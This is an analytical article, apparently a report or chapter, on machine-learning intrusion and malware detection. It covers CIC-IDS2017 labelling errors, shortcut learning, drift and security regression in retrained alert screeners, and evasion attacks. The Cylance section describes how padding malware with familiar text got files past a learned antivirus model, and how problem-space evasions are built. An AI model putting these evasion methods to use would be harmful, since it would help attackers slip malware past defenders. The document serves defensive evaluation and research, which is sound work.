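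The correction also could not fix an attack that the researchers had run wrongly. Hulk, a denial-of-service tool, is supposed to make a web server hold connections open. The version used in 2017 sent requests to close them, and Engelen and colleagues concluded the attack was ineffective. Hulk accounts for about 41% of the attack flows in the original dataset, and the model detected 99% of them.

A second audit, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin et al., 2022), found unlabelled attacks, duplicated packets and packets in the wrong order. The largest labelling gap was on Thursday afternoon, when a compromised Windows Vista machine scanned the rest of the network. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) compared the versions of the dataset and counted 64,185 flows from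 this scan in Lanvin's version. Neither the original nor Engelen's correction labelled any of them as attacks, so a detector that correctly flagged the scan would have appeared to raise tens of thousands of false alarms. Pekar and Jozsa also removed about 2.6 million duplicate packets, 4.6% of the total.

Pekar and Jozsa then trained random forests on five versions of the dataset, two of which they had made with a different flow program. The models scored highly on all five. Pekar and Jozsa describe this as robustness, but they also warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data. The warning seems more important, because if a model does about equally well whether or not a quarter of its examples are faulty, its score cannot be used to judge whether the examples are sound. Engelen and colleagues observed that earlier researchers had treated good results on CIC-IDS2017 as enough to confirm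 that the dataset was correct.

### How a model learns the wrong thing

Training fits a model to whatever separates attack examples from benign ones. If an artifact of how the traffic was recorded separates them better than the attack itself does, the model will rely on the artifact. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The botnet flows are a clear case. TCP uses a packet marked RST to reset a connection, often because the other side has refused it. The controller refused most of the botnet's connections, so the model trained on the original data learned to treat RST packets as a sign of a botnet, when they were really a sign of failed connections, which are common on any network. After the correction, the model got nearly perfect results by relying heavily on the absence of RST packets, which is hardly distinctive of botnets either.

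Port numbers are an even easier shortcut. The timetable lists port 444 for the Heartbleed attack, which steals data from the memory of a server that handles encrypted connections. Encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. A model given the port number might learn to identify Heartbleed by port 444. It would then catch all 11 Heartbleed flows in the dataset but miss the attack on nearly every real web server. Pekar and Jozsa left out ports and addresses for this kind of reason.

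Models that read raw packets can find subtler clues, such as the time-to-live value, a number that the sender writes into each packet and every router along the way reduces by one. It commonly starts at 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows. Suppose all the attacks come from a Linux machine two routers away, while the harmless Linux machines sit on the victim's own network. The attack packets arrive with a value of 62 and the harmless Linux packets with 64, so the rule "62 means attack" classifies every packet correctly. On another network, 62 would mean only that the sender was probably a Linux machine two routers away.

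Deleting the obvious clues does not solve the problem. In CIC-IDS2017, the model could classify leftover fragments by attack using their header length, packet count, smallest segment size and initial window size (how much data the sender was ready to receive). Those values came from the attack tools, not from what the attacks did. For some kinds of attack, the model classified the fragments more accurately than the flows that contained the attack.

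Finding shortcuts like these requires seeing how the model decides. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) turned opaque models into decision trees. They ran data through a trained model, recorded its verdicts, and trained a tree to reproduce those verdicts rather than the true labels. Once pruned, the tree is a short series of tests on each flow that a network expert can read. If the first test is whether the time-to-live is below 63, the expert knows something is wrong. Jacobs and colleagues applied the method to published models, including some trained on CIC-IDS2017, and found shortcuts behind several excellent scores.

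The tree only imitates the model, so its explanation is only as reliable as its agreement with the model. It also doesn't show which questions are legitimate. After the correction, the model in Engelen's study began to use the time between packets to detect Slowhttptest. This timing is a legitimate signal because the attack sends fragments of a request at intervals, and a human analyst would look for the same thing. A suspicious question needs a further test, such as repeating the attack from a machine with a different time-to-live and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

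### Why network attacks are a hard subject for machine learning

More careful preparation of the dataset would have prevented the FIN error. Other difficulties are inherent in intrusion detection, and Sommer and Paxson described them in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), seven years before CIC-IDS2017 was recorded. They asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors on their networks when researchers had published so many. Machine learning was already succeeding elsewhere, for instance in recommending products and reading printed text.

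Part of their answer was that those successes involve recognising more of what the model has already seen, as when a shop recommends books like the ones a customer has bought. An anomaly detector has to do nearly the opposite and find attacks that resemble nothing in its training data. A supervised classifier avoids this difficulty only for attacks like those it learned from.

Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in recommendation systems. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to spend time on each false alarm, and a single missed attack can do serious damage.

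Network traffic is far more varied than people expect, even within one organisation and over short periods. The mix of applications, the length of connections and the amount of data all vary widely without any attack. At Berkeley, new senders were so common that being unusual was almost useless as a sign of danger. Software imitating 25 users for five days is unlikely to reproduce much of this variety, and a detector trained on little variety will flag a lot of traffic on a real network.

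Realistic data would help, but organisations seldom release their network traffic because it exposes what people read and write, and anonymising it can remove information a detector needs. Simulated traffic avoids the privacy problem but is less realistic.

Another difficulty, which Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap, arises after an alert. An anomaly score indicates that a flow is unlike the others. The analyst must then decide whether the flow is an attack, which depends on what the organisation permits, and how to respond. One company may forbid large file transfers between employees, while at a university they may be routine.

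They thought machine learning could still be useful for intrusion detection, and advised researchers to pick a narrow task, understand what the detector responds to, and examine its mistakes by hand. The Berkeley and Dropbox detectors largely followed this approach, unlike a general classifier trained on 14 kinds of attack from one simulated network.

### Ten common mistakes in 30 papers

Methodological problems in machine learning security research extend beyond CIC-IDS2017. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, in which the data do not represent what the system will face in use, was the most common and was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, in which a model or its designers benefit from information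 that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Laboratory-only evaluations and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half.

These counts rest on reviewers' judgement, and a mistake on the list does not always change a paper's result. Sampling bias is also hard to avoid when no representative data exist. But the audit covered malware analysis and other areas as well as network traffic, and its papers came from the venues with the toughest reviewing, so weaker publications are unlikely to have done better.

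### What public datasets are still good for

The best argument for datasets like CIC-IDS2017 is that outsiders can check them. Sharafaldin and colleagues published the raw packets, the addresses of the attackers and the times of the attacks. Engelen and colleagues chose the dataset for their audit partly because it was open, and they needed the raw packets to rebuild the flows. Nobody can check the Sophos figures this way, because they depend on clients' private alerts. Public data also let two teams test their methods on the same traffic and a third repeat the work.

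Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful studies disagree about which kind of model is best. In one, random forests came first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two types of neural network. In another, a simple neural network came first, and in a third, the best model was a recurrent neural network, which reads events in sequence. Le attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how the studies tested their models, because those differences can change a score by more than the gap between the models. A lead of tenths of a percentage point is therefore weak evidence for buying or building one model over another.

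A more serious problem is that a model may not work on traffic from somewhere else. In *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained four classifiers on CIC-IDS2017, on its 2018 successor, and on a corrected version of each. The classifiers were nearly perfect when tested on the same dataset they were trained on, but only about as accurate as guessing when tested on a different one, except for a few combinations of attack and dataset.

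The successor dataset came from the same institute and covers many of the same kinds of attack. If a model fails on it, there is little reason to expect the model to work on the network of a hospital or a bank. The result does not show whether a model trained on the hospital's own traffic would work there. Some of the failure may come from anomalies in the data rather than from real differences between the networks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) examined both datasets for errors in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, and Engelen's earlier audit had found faulty flows in the successor.

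Researchers still use the dataset, but more carefully. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) used CIC-IDS2017 and two other public datasets to study when a retrained detector should replace the old one. They found that flows with identical features had ended up in both the training and the test data, which lets a model score well by memorizing them. They repeated the main experiments with each group of identical flows confined to one role, such as training or testing. Their broadest conclusions held, but they had to narrow some claims about particular methods. Automatic replacement had done harm in some of the controlled experiments, but it did none when they replayed real traffic in time order 13 times.

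Other researchers are looking for better datasets. *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025) re-examines a public dataset that records both network traffic and activity on the machines of a large IT system. The dataset includes a long attack-free period and intrusions modelled on those of skilled, persistent groups, which brings it closer to what a SOC sees. The paper re-examines it because it has issues of its own.

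### What to ask about "99% accuracy"

A vendor or a paper that claims 99% accuracy should be able to answer these questions:

- How common were attacks in the test? With attacks at 20% of flows, as in CIC-IDS2017, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 96%. At the one in 10,000 of Axelsson's medical example, the same detector manages about 1%.
- What would a trivial detector score? One that never raised an alert would be about 80% accurate on CIC-IDS2017.
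- What are the recall and precision for each kind of attack, and how many examples does each figure rest on?
- Where did the harmless traffic come from? Real employees produce oddities that a script leaves out, and those oddities cause false alarms.
- Who decided which events were attacks, and did anyone check a sample by hand? For a public dataset, which corrected version did the test use?
- Could the same attack, or an identical flow, appear in both the training and the test data? The SQL injection flows in CIC-IDS2017 all come from a single two-minute run, so any division of them tests the model on an attack it has already met.
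- Which features drive the verdicts, and can a network expert explain why an attacker would find them hard to change?
- Has anyone tested the model on a network that contributed nothing to its training, and on traffic recorded later than its training data?
- How many alerts a day would it raise on the buyer's own network? A trial on a few weeks of stored traffic can answer this without any labels, because it only requires counting the alerts.

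## What changing traffic does to a trained alert screener

A detector that works well when installed can get worse even if nobody changes it. Employees adopt new software, attackers change their methods, and vendors publish new detection rules, all of which cause drift. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but a retrained model can catch more attacks overall and still miss many that the old one caught.

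### Two kinds of drift

Write *x* for the features of an event and *y* for whether it is malicious. The probability of meeting a given combination of the two is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) describes which events occur and how often. P(*y* | *x*), which a classifier tries to estimate, is the chance that an event with features *x* is malicious. Either can change, and many papers call both changes "concept drift".

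Suppose a company installs a new backup program on 3,000 laptops, and each laptop sends data to a server every night on a previously unused port. P(*x*) has changed, but older kinds of event should still be labelled the same way. The model wasn't trained on traffic like this and might flag all 3,000 laptops, though a few labelled examples would correct it.

Suppose intruders start using the same remote-support program as the company's helpdesk. The helpdesk opens about 1,000 sessions a day, and intruders add five that look the same. The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), hardly changes, but the chance that a session is malicious rises from almost nothing to about 1 in 200. Retraining on the same features cannot fix this, because it raises the score of every session, including the helpdesk's. The model needs a new feature, such as whether the session has a support ticket.

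### Why random tests hide drift

Researchers often shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the model trains on some events that happened after the ones it is tested on. The effect is large for malware, which comes in families of related programs. The shuffled training set probably contains a relative of almost every test item, whereas a detector in use has to judge families that did not exist when it was trained.

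*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared how two published malware detectors perform on shuffled and chronological data, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. It scored the detectors by F1, which is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) for precision *p* and recall *r* and is high only when both are. With shuffled data, a linear model scored 0.91 and a random forest 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the same detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32.

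An unrealistic base rate can hide even this. With 90% malware in both sets, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, but a detector that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on such data.

Those apps are now about ten years old, but newer data lead to the same conclusion. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained detectors on the first two years and held back the last month of each for testing. The best detector did as follows:

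| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months, 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last column is the worrying one for a SOC because it shows that false alarms became rarer as the detector got worse. Analysts would have had a shorter alert queue and no obvious reason to complain.

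Despite the overall decline, scores recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022. The averages also give every year equal weight, although the data contain only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025. In practice, operators would update a detector during those 11 years. Apps also differ from network alerts, and *INSOMNIA*, by Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues, warns that intrusion detection has difficulties of its own.

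### A frozen screener against two that adapt

Ndichu and Ozawa (2026), in *STRAL*, tested an alert screener, a model that reads alerts from other tools and decides which ones an analyst should see. The results described here come from the study's October revision. They are not comparable with the results first released in May 2026 because the methods changed too much.

Their largest dataset, NAD-CD, holds alerts from a network intrusion detection system, each labeled as important or not. An important alert is not necessarily a confirmed attack. *Stream Clustering Guided Supervised Learning for Classifying NIDS Alerts*, an earlier paper by the dataset's creators, Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares, describes the need for such labels. It mentions a system that raised over 200,000 alerts a day, more than 95% of them about threats of low importance.

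Ndichu and Ozawa took a 10% sample of alerts and kept it in time order. They trained the model on the first 207,478 alerts, set its threshold on the next 120,650 and tested it on the last 845,380, about 1.9% of which were important. They measured the test period in alerts rather than days, so the results do not show how many weeks a model stays useful.

All three strategies began with the same gradient-boosted trees and the same threshold, which allowed at most one false positive per 1,000 unimportant alerts in the threshold-setting data. The frozen model never changed. The adapting model, STRAL, worked in a loop:

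1. It watched its own scores for a shift.
2. When it detected one, it requested labels for about 50 of the last 5,000 alerts. Half were the alerts closest to the threshold and half were those with the highest scores.
3. It added up to ten trees, fitted only to the newly labelled alerts.
4. It used the updated model on later alerts, and waited for at least 2,000 of them before watching for another shift.

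The third strategy, Guard, added a check before step 4. It compared the updated model with the current one on stored, labelled alerts and rejected the update if recall fell or false positives rose.

| NAD-CD sample | Frozen | STRAL | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important alerts caught, of 16,077 | 5,805 | 6,477 | 5,805 |
| Recall | 36.1% | 40.3% | 36.1% |
| False positives | 1,400 | 3,517 | 1,400 |
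| Frozen model's detections lost | – | 2,328 | 0 |
| New detections gained | – | 3,000 | 0 |
| Labels used | 0 | 2,000 | 3,550 |

STRAL's recall rose by four percentage points, but it missed 40% of the important alerts that the frozen model had caught. Each net extra detection came with about three more false positives. On the complete dataset, with 8.45 million test alerts, STRAL gained 25,884 detections and lost 9,709, again with many more false positives.

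Each alert carries an identifier for the rule that raised it, and 392 of the 695 identifiers in the test data never appeared in training. STRAL's recall on important alerts was lower than the frozen model's when the identifier had appeared in training (47.4% against 52.5%) and higher when it had not (32.4% against 18.1%).

Ndichu and Ozawa caution that the changing identifiers do not by themselves prove drift or explain the frozen model's results. Each identifier refers to a rule rather than an attack, so if a vendor replaces one rule with two more specific ones, the identifiers change even though the traffic stays the same. The frozen model's recall also varied from 18.5% to 52.2% across ten stretches of the test data, but this isn't clear evidence of drift either, because the share of important alerts varied too, from 1.0% to 4.4%.

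The identifiers may also have given the model a shortcut like those in CIC-IDS2017, because each identifier in the sample had only one label. When Ndichu and Ozawa removed them, the frozen model's recall was only 10.1%, and STRAL reduced it to 5.3%. Their selection procedure also chose a different weighting for important alerts in that test, so they could not attribute the whole drop to the identifiers.

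Three smaller tests used synthetic alerts from simulated company networks. *AIT Alert Data Set*, a page by the German research group FKIE-CAD, lists eight of these simulations, each lasting four to six days. On two streams of about 4,000 alerts, STRAL cut false positives from 14 to 11 and from six to five without losing a detection. On the third stream, of about 487,000 alerts, STRAL raised false positives from 522 to 546, lost six detections and gained one. Guard cut false positives on that stream to 471 but lost two detections.

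### Noticing change and refusing to decide

STRAL checks for shifts with ADWIN, a method that keeps a window of recent values and tries dividing it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN signals a shift and drops the older part. Other monitors compare the features themselves with those from a reference period.

Both approaches would detect the backup program but would probably miss five intruders among 1,000 helpdesk sessions. An alarm also does not show that the model has become worse or that a new one would be better. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that better traffic monitors did not lead to better decisions about replacing a model in any setting they tested.

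On the NAD-CD sample, Ndichu and Ozawa also tried ignoring drift alarms and updating the model every 10,000 alerts with randomly chosen labels. This schedule used 2,000 labels, as many as STRAL. It gained 2,217 new detections and lost 835, while STRAL gained 3,000 and lost 2,328. The schedule therefore had higher recall, at 44.7%, and it also raised fewer false positives. On the largest synthetic stream, however, it used 2,000 labels without changing a single decision. The schedule and STRAL differed in how they chose labels as well as when, but the comparison gives little support for relying on drift alarms.

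A detection system can also set aside unfamiliar items instead of relying on the model's classification. Transcend, a method for malware detectors, does this by comparing each new item with the training examples of the class the model has assigned to it. If the model classifies an app as harmless, Transcend measures how much the app differs from the harmless training apps, then calculates the share of those apps that were at least as unusual. A share of 40% means the app is ordinary, but at 1% the classification has little support, and the app is quarantined until an expert examines it. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020) gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and tested it on five years of malware, after correcting biases in the original evaluation.

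People have to review the items a model quarantines. When Pendlebury and colleagues added a rejection rule of this kind to their linear model, its average F1 over two years rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but the rule set aside 10,283 apps, about 14% of those tested. They cite an estimate that an average company could label about 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, labeling the quarantined apps would take about 129 days. The same rule slightly lowered the random forest's score. Rejection also fails when an attack resembles familiar activity, as the intruders' remote-support sessions do.

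### Labels that are scarce, late or wrong

Labelling takes a lot of work, so many systems request labels only for the items with the least certain predictions. Pendlebury and colleagues found this efficient. Labelling the most uncertain 1% of apps each month, 709 in all, raised the linear model's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71, while labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82.

This approach never selects the model's confident mistakes for labeling. If the model gives an intruder's session a score of 0.02, the score is far from the threshold, so nobody checks the session. Random selection gives every item some chance of a label. On NAD-CD, requesting random labels after each drift alarm raised recall to 70.2%, but with more than twice STRAL's false positives.

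In these experiments, every label was also immediate and correct, but a SOC may not discover an intrusion for weeks. Suppose an intrusion begins on 1 March, analysts close its alerts as harmless, and the team uses those labels to retrain the model on 31 March. The new model is trained to treat the intruder's activity as normal, so it is less likely to flag that activity while the intruder is still inside.

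Waiting for reliable labels means training on older data. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to settle. Even then, some turn out to be wrong. Haque and colleagues found that 5.2% of the apps from 2017 they had labelled malicious now count as harmless.

Analysts' mistakes can also become training data, for example at Sophos, and so can a model's own. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe an experiment by Kan and others in which a malware detector got worse after being retrained on its own unverified verdicts.

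Attackers can get past a fixed model by altering a file, as researchers did with the Cylance detector in 2019. If a model keeps learning, an attacker who understands how it updates can also gradually change what it treats as normal. For example, if a detector flags any server that sends out at least 30% more data than in the previous week, an intruder who starts from 10 GB and adds 25% a week reaches about 93 GB after ten weeks without an alert. Comparing each week with a fixed period from before the intrusion would catch this, but it would eventually also flag servers whose legitimate traffic had grown.

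### When a new model forgets old attacks

Training on recent examples adjusts a model to fit them without protecting what it learned earlier. The model can lose that earlier learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Haque and colleagues tested a model that identifies malware families, updating it year by year with only that year's samples. After the 2024 update, its average F1 across all the years was 13%, compared with 82% for a model retrained on all the samples up to then.

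Forgetting was milder when the model only had to separate malicious apps from harmless ones. After the final update, the model trained only on new data averaged 73%, compared with 89% for full retraining. Replaying a few old samples during each update raised the 73% to 81%. Even so, *MADAR* (2025) warns that attackers can bring back old malware, or slightly altered versions of it, once a detector has forgotten it.

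Overall scores can miss the problem completely. Here is an invented screener that handles 100,000 events, 200 of them malicious. The team retrained it on a month that had plenty of password guessing but no logins with stolen credentials, then tested both versions on the same events:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing caught, of 180 | 162 | 176 |
| Stolen-credential logins caught, of 20 | 16 | 2 |
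| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 99.88% |
| Overall recall | 89% | 89% |
| Recall on stolen credentials | 80% | 10% |

Precision is also the same, at 64%. The new model gained 14 detections and lost 14, which cancel out in every overall measure. But the attacks it now misses are more dangerous than the ones it now catches, because a stolen password that works gives an intruder immediate access.

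Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call such losses security regression. In their experiments, as much as 3–6% of the malware that a detector had caught got past it after an update, sometimes even though average performance had improved. They roughly halved these losses by penalizing the new model during training when its output moved away from the old model's. The penalty gave extra weight to examples that the old model had judged correctly. This method needs a trustworthy old model, and if the meaning of an event has changed, the penalty also slows the new model in learning the new meaning.

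A team can instead test each new model before it replaces the old one. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that testing helped when the new model had trained on about a quarter as many examples as the old one, but had no benefit on average when both had trained on similar amounts. A SOC that updates its model from a few dozen fresh labels is much closer to the first case.

The test's reliability depends on the examples in it. On the NAD-CD sample, Guard rejected all 71 updates it considered. Its stored examples included important alerts from the original model's training data, which probably favoured that model. On the complete dataset, Guard accepted one update out of 511 and gained 1,935 detections without losing any, but it needed 25,550 labels, about 13 for each extra detection. On the largest synthetic stream, it lost two detections despite the check, because a model that does no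 worse on past alerts can still do worse on future ones.

Such a test should measure recall for each type of attack and include a stored set of old attacks that the team does not use for training. It also helps to run the old and new models on the same live alerts for a while and have an analyst read the alerts that only the old model flags. With the invented screener, those alerts would include 14 logins with stolen credentials.

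## How altered files passed the Cylance detector in 2019

An attacker can also make a detector fail by disguising the attack, even when neither the model nor normal activity has changed. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a way to fool CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a learned model. Skylight's researchers added harmless text to known malware, and the product then classified most of the altered files as harmless, although the malware still worked.

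*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, calls this kind of attack evasion. It classes evasion as an integrity violation, alongside poisoning. An evading attacker changes only the model's input, whereas a poisoning attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. For generative AI, the taxonomy also lists prompt injection, which uses misleading text to steer a language model.

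### What Skylight found and what Cylance disputed

CylancePROTECT, which BlackBerry then owned, scored program files from −1 (most malicious) to 1 (most harmless). Skylight tested 384 malicious files from online collections. The added text raised their average score from −0.92 to 0.63, and about 84% of them passed, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that adding more text raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. The researchers also ran altered files on virtual machines that CylancePROTECT was protecting, and no other part of the product stopped them.

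Cylance's model reduced each file to about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text inside the file. The company also kept a list of exceptions that could override the model for particular families of programs. Skylight suspected that Cylance had later retrained the model to stop wrongly flagging these legitimate programs, and that the model had ended up giving too much weight to the text they contained. Skylight was guessing about the retraining, but the effect on the scores is established. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of attributes typical of harmless files.

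BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, but disputed Skylight's claim of a universal bypass. The technique worked 50% of the time in the company's own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw. "Universal" was too strong, since the product still caught 44 of Skylight's files. But a disguise that works half the time is still very useful to an attacker, and the warning describes the effort required as low at either success rate.

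Cylance added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had corrected its cloud scoring by 21 July, three days after Skylight published its findings without warning the company first (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*).

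The evidence that the repair worked is mixed. Cylance asked a testing company, SE Labs, to try the same techniques and some others on the updated product. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says the product detected every altered file, but does not give the number of files. In September, Skylight said its method still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the changes to stop the published version of the method, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow other versions.

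### Why adding harmless content works

An invented detector scores files on three features. It adds 4 points if a program inserts code into other programs, adds 3 if most of the file is encrypted, and subtracts 0.5 for each piece of text that is common in well-known software. It flags any file that scores above 2. The last two columns show possible repairs, one that counts at most four pieces of text and one that ignores text completely.

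| File | Inserts code | Encrypted | Familiar text | Score | Score with text capped | Score without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Yes | Yes | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The same malware, padded | Yes | Yes | 12 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Legitimate parental-control program | Yes | Yes | 14 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Familiar text lowers the score because it appeared mostly in harmless files in the training data. The model has learned this correlation as a shortcut, much like a model that identifies Heartbleed by its port number. Here, though, an attacker deliberately exploits the shortcut by adding text that the program never uses, without changing the parts that do the damage.

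Both repairs catch the padded malware, but they also flag the parental-control program. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, predicted to Vice that retraining would be difficult for this reason. He said the bias was there because the product had been raising false alarms. A real model has thousands of other features that might distinguish the two programs, so repairing it need not cause as many false alarms.

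### Altering a file and altering its features

Many published attacks change the numbers that a model receives instead of the file or traffic those numbers describe. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines the difference formally. A detector takes a real object *z*, such as a program, and computes a list of features φ(*z*) = *x*. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the model classify *x* + δ as harmless. A problem-space attack must produce a new working object *z*′ whose features φ(*z*′) the model classifies as harmless.

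Feature-space attacks often use the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For the invented detector, the gradient is the three weights (4, 3 and −0.5). The fastest way to lower the score is therefore to change the first two features from "yes" to "no", which takes the malware from 7 to 0. These values are easy to change in a list of features, but a program that no longer inserts code into other programs may no longer do what the attacker wants, and the list does not show how to write a program that has the new values and still does.

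Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on a realistic attack, and the Cylance case meets them unevenly:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change. Anyone who had a malicious file could add text to it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The program must still do its job, and Skylight's altered files ran.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever happens to the file before the model scores it. The tampering checks that Cylance added work against this.
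- **Plausibility.** The result should look normal to a person. An analyst who opened one of the altered files might have wondered why it contained so much text from an unrelated product, but the product decided without an analyst.

Network traffic is harder to alter because many of its features depend on one another. If a flow has ten packets and 5,000 bytes, its average packet is 500 bytes. A feature-space attack might change only the average, raising it to 900, but no such flow can exist. To reach that average across ten packets, a real attacker would have to add 4,000 bytes of padding, which raises the total to 9,000 and may lengthen the connection. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, and any of them could make the flow look more suspicious.

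A high success rate in feature space may therefore include many attacks that nobody could carry out. By Pierazzi and colleagues' count, only about 40 of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years dealt with malware, and many of those studied attacks only in feature space. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier study of network attacks for the same reason. It also objects that reviews of practical attacks ignored the continual changes to modern models, which mean that an alteration that works today may fail after the next update.

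Evasion is still possible under these four constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues built a system that automatically transplants code into malicious Android apps while respecting all of them. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the system produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average. These apps evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion.

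### Do real attackers bother with the model?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals mostly get past learned detectors by simpler means than computing gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. The database now includes the Cylance bypass, but the people who carried it out were researchers, and they didn't use gradients.

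The researchers also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so a person had to judge them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then examined a small number of the others and found tricks known for decades.

An evasion contest in 2021 gave a similar result. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of attempts does not measure the time an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

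An attacker can get past a detector more cheaply than by studying its model. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, made the same argument about his company's priorities. He said the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious feature in common. Berlin works for a vendor with a reason to play down attacks on models, but criminals do have to pay for their tools, which supports his argument.

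*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) interprets what appears to be the same phishing data differently. It describes more than 9,000 pages that evaded a commercial detector and takes them as evidence that real attackers are adopting adversarial techniques. "Evaded" overstates the result, because the detector was uncertain about these pages and passed them to people. Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. A phisher who distorts a logo because it seems to work is evading a learned detector, even if he doesn't know there is one.

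The sceptical evidence is also incomplete, because a successful evasion raises no alert and analysts cannot tell from a file that passes how its maker arrived at it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim. Attackers can also work without gradients by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best, a strategy that *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes as realistic.

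The Cylance case only partly fits the sceptical view. The change to the files was crude, but finding it took specialists who could reverse-engineer the product. The CERT Coordination Center warned that once they had published it, even unsophisticated attackers could use it. A team deciding how much to worry should therefore consider how hard an attack is to reuse, as well as how hard it is to discover.

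### How defences stand in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data with their correct labels. If the invented detector's training set included a lot of padded malware, familiar text would be a weaker sign that a file is harmless, and its weight would move towards zero. The method protects best against the alterations in the training set. If those alterations exist only in feature space, the training is wasted on attacks that cannot happen.

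Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that a decade of research has not solved even toy problems, such as resisting very small changes to an input, and that weak evaluations have often held the work back. Raff, Benaroch and Farris add that existing defences take substantial resources and reduce accuracy, and argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for a hardened model. For network detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly finds that most defences against gradient attacks use substantial resources for little benefit, because outsiders rarely have access to the model and its features constrain each other. According to the paper, the most practical attack is to make blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model.

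A defence that takes less work is to choose features that are hard to fake. An intruder who spreads a scan of 250 machines over 15 seconds stays within the earlier rule's limit of 100 machines in five seconds. If the limit were 100 machines a day, the same scan would take three days, although the rule would also flag more legitimate machines. The Berkeley email detector's count of earlier visits to a site is also hard to fake, but the attacker who used a Dropbox page didn't need to fake it, because Dropbox already had those visits. Designers therefore have to consider whether an attacker could get a feature from a legitimate service, as well as whether they could fake it.

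Layered detection uses additional detectors to catch attacks that get past the model. Suppose 88% of altered malware passes a file scanner, and a second detector that watches what programs do catches 70% of malware regardless of any added text. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.88 × 0.3, or about 26% of altered malware. A second scanner that relied on the same text as the first might add almost nothing. Adding a detector also adds false alarms.

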